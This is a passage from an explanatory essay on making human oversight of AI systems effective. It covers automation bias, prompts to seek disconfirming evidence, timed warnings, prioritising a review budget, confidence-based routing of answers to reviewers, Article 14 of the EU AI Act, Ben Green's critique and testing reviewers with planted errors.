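An AI system can also leave more of the decision to the person by flagging information instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without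 AI. But people may also make less use of a flag than of a recommendation when the system is right.

Requiring people to form their own view before they see the AI's takes time and annoys them. A bank employee with seven seconds per payment can't do it. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who typically abandon such systems.

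### Looking for evidence that could expose an error

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers most often failed because their checks could not have revealed the defect. A prompt could ask the programmer what she would see if the program had ignored one of its requirements. For the billing program, this might lead her to enter a charge and an equal refund.

The value of a check depends on how likely a defective program is to pass it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the program ignores refunds, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the program passes a check, the odds become

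odds after = odds before × P(pass | defect) / P(pass | no defect).

If she reruns the example she was given, which contains no refunds, the program will pass whether or not it has the defect, so the chance of a defect stays at 20% even after ten reruns. If she enters the charge and refund, a program with the defect might pass only 5% of the time, because of some other mistake. If the program passes this test, the odds of a defect fall to 1 to 80, or a chance of about 1.2%.

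Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such prompts, but related research gives the prompts some support. Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), objects that with cognitive forcing, people still get an explanation of only the answer the machine has chosen. He proposes that an AI system present evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the choice to the person. A loan officer would then see the evidence that Lucie will repay her mortgage next to the evidence that she won't.

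*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when it listed its sources. But people have to be willing to check the evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites research in which people became better at checking an AI system's data analysis when the system divided the work into smaller goals, stated its assumptions, and let people edit both.

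A prompt for evidence costs less than reviewing everything, but the person has to know enough about the subject to answer it.

### Interrupting at the right moment

Someone who has stopped paying attention won't ask herself what could be wrong. Software could warn her, either about the AI system in general or about something it is doing at that moment.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested general warnings in three experiments on medical decisions. They found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI system, and that emphasizing how often the system was wrong worked better than emphasizing how often it was right. Both figures contain the same information, so this change is easy to make. But a general warning doesn't help people identify which answers to doubt.

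A timed warning might appear when an agent is about to pay a new account or delete files, or when it seems to be stuck. If software had alerted a manager after the agent that called itself "Alex Turner" had waited ten turns for a reply, she could have prevented the other 71. An LLM annotated Wang and colleagues' failed runs and estimated that a rule for detecting stuck agents could have caught the problem in 40% of them, and that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 74%. The researchers didn't test these estimates by rerunning the agents with either safeguard.

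Noticing a problem is also not enough to correct it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or software flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next step but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the error. A warning that "the agent never sent its question to Alex Turner" would therefore help a manager more than a warning that the agent has stopped making progress.

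People who get too many warnings start to ignore them, which physicians call alert fatigue. If the bank's software warned about every new account number, most warnings would concern legitimate payments, and the employee would soon click past them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest drawing people's attention back when a task requires it, but researchers have not yet shown that software can identify those moments.

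### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Training could help people recognize errors, depending on what it teaches. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill helped people catch silent defects, but experience with AI agents didn't. Ghosh and colleagues found that people more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their minds about its work after a second look. They may have become complacent, or judged the work correctly the first time.

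Expertise in the subject only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

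These studies compared people who already differed in experience, so they can't show how much a training course would help. The closest thing to a test of training is Dissanayake and colleagues' second round, in which participants improved after seeing which defects they had missed. An employer could give staff similar practice with planted errors. It would also have to let them do some of the work without AI, because Bainbridge's argument implies that they will otherwise lose the skill they need to judge the AI's output.

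### Spending a limited review budget

No remedy gives a reviewer time to check everything, so she has to choose. She should start with the outputs where a minute of her time prevents the most harm:

value per minute = P(error) × P(review fixes it | error) × harm / minutes

Here are three hypothetical outputs.

| Output | Chance of an error | Chance that review fixes it | Harm if it gets through | Review time | Value per minute |
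|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll formula | 2% | 50% | $10,000 | 30 minutes | $3.33 |
| Customer refund | 5% | 80% | $200 | 4 minutes | $2.00 |
| Chart for a meeting | 10% | 90% | $50 | 5 minutes | $0.90 |

She should review the payroll formula first, even though it is the least likely to be wrong and she has only a 50% chance of fixing it if it is.

When the outputs are all of the same kind, a reviewer can start with those most likely to be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used an LLM to set the order in which people should check entries in two collections of English sentences translated into logical formulas. People were to start with entries for which the LLM's output was unreadable, then check those it labeled "unsure", then those it rejected, and finally those it approved. The approved entries were the most accurate in every comparison, and the "unsure" entries were the least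 accurate in most.

The weakness of this approach is that errors the LLM is confident about go to the end of the queue, where nobody may ever look. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample from the end. If 100 randomly chosen outputs are all correct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of that group are wrong. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of finding 100 correct outputs in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. (This assumes that she would recognize an error if she saw one.)

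### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two AI systems can make equally many errors and still require different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, demonstrated this with 16 systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Most of the researchers work at the company Scale AI. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a chosen level of confidence were to go through automatically, and the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

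R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that go through automatically, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the accuracy of the answers that people review. Nobody actually reviewed the answers. The researchers assumed that h was 90%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to reach the 76% reliability target.

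| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

At 15 minutes per review, checking Sonnet 5's answers would take 24 fewer hours per 1,000 cases than checking GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted whether it was right. The formula implies that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that could skip review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

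Both systems did better than 76% because the researchers were cautious. They chose the confidence level using half of the cases, aiming for 81%, and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range was at least 76%. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its answers to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%.

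The exact amount of review also depends on which confidence levels a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse steps make comparisons at a single target noisy.

The assumption about reviewers matters more. If GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, a little over a third of the answers it sent to reviewers were wrong. Reviewers who saw its answers might be right 95% of the time when it was right but, like the very experienced radiologists, only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would then be about 77%, and GPT-5.4 would miss the target.

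Hiding the AI system's answer from reviewers might prevent this. It would also keep the work of cognitive forcing manageable, because reviewers would have to form their own view only on the cases the system was least sure about.

### Oversight as a job

People also have to be willing to do the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what would have helped and designed a better interface on paper.

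Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points in areas where they knew the AI was weak, or checking that it had treated borderline cases fairly. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may have kept them motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors unless those are also the answers the AI misgrades.

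Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and how the AI reached its decisions. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to discuss cases with other overseers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues relate these wishes to SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master skills, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

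For the bank employee, autonomy might mean choosing which payments to investigate, and tolerable demands would mean reviewing far fewer than 500 payments an hour. Both would require the bank to pay for more staff or approve payments more slowly. The workshops give reasons to think people would prefer such a job, but no evidence that they would catch more fraud. The bank could give her some autonomy within a review budget by assigning her the riskiest payments and letting her choose the rest.

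### What Article 14 requires

EU law will require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would cover SmartCredit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

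- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Developers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it. Another article requires that organization to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

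These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in the AI Act, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Of the requirements in Article 14, the experiments relate most closely to awareness of automation bias, and they give it limited support. Vicente and Matute found that warnings help, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left most of the silent defects in place despite a warning about the automatic checks. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

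### Green's objection and tests of oversight

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. The policies then make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human seems to be in control, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate the algorithms. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it.

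Whether weak oversight does good or harm depends on what the organization would have done without it. The bank employee in the earlier example prevented 27% of the losses from fraud. That is a benefit if the bank would have automated its payments anyway, but Green points out that the bank might not have. If managers approved the system only because someone would check each payment, the promise of oversight helped cause the other 73% of the losses.

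Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it requires effective oversight, so an employee who clicks "approve" every seven seconds wouldn't satisfy it. This is a good answer to Green only if somebody checks whether the oversight is effective. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course, but neither fact shows how many errors the staff catch.

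Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the plan. Chatrath and colleagues' method could supply part of the evidence, since it calculates how accurate reviewers must be for a system to meet its target. An organization would still have to test whether its reviewers are that accurate.

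A bank could plant errors to measure how often an employee catches them. Airport security already uses a version of this test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. The bank could insert 50 fake fraudulent payments into a month's work and cancel any that the employee approved. If she stopped 20 of them, her true detection rate would probably be between 28% and 54%. The bank could compare that range with the detection rate it assumed when it decided to automate.

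Such a test covers only the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. People who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual, so the planted payments should look like real ones and arrive unannounced. The bank should repeat the test after the system goes into use, because people may check less as they get used to it. If the employee still misses too many planted errors after the bank gives her more time and better information, the bank should limit what the system can pay without a fuller check, or stop using it.
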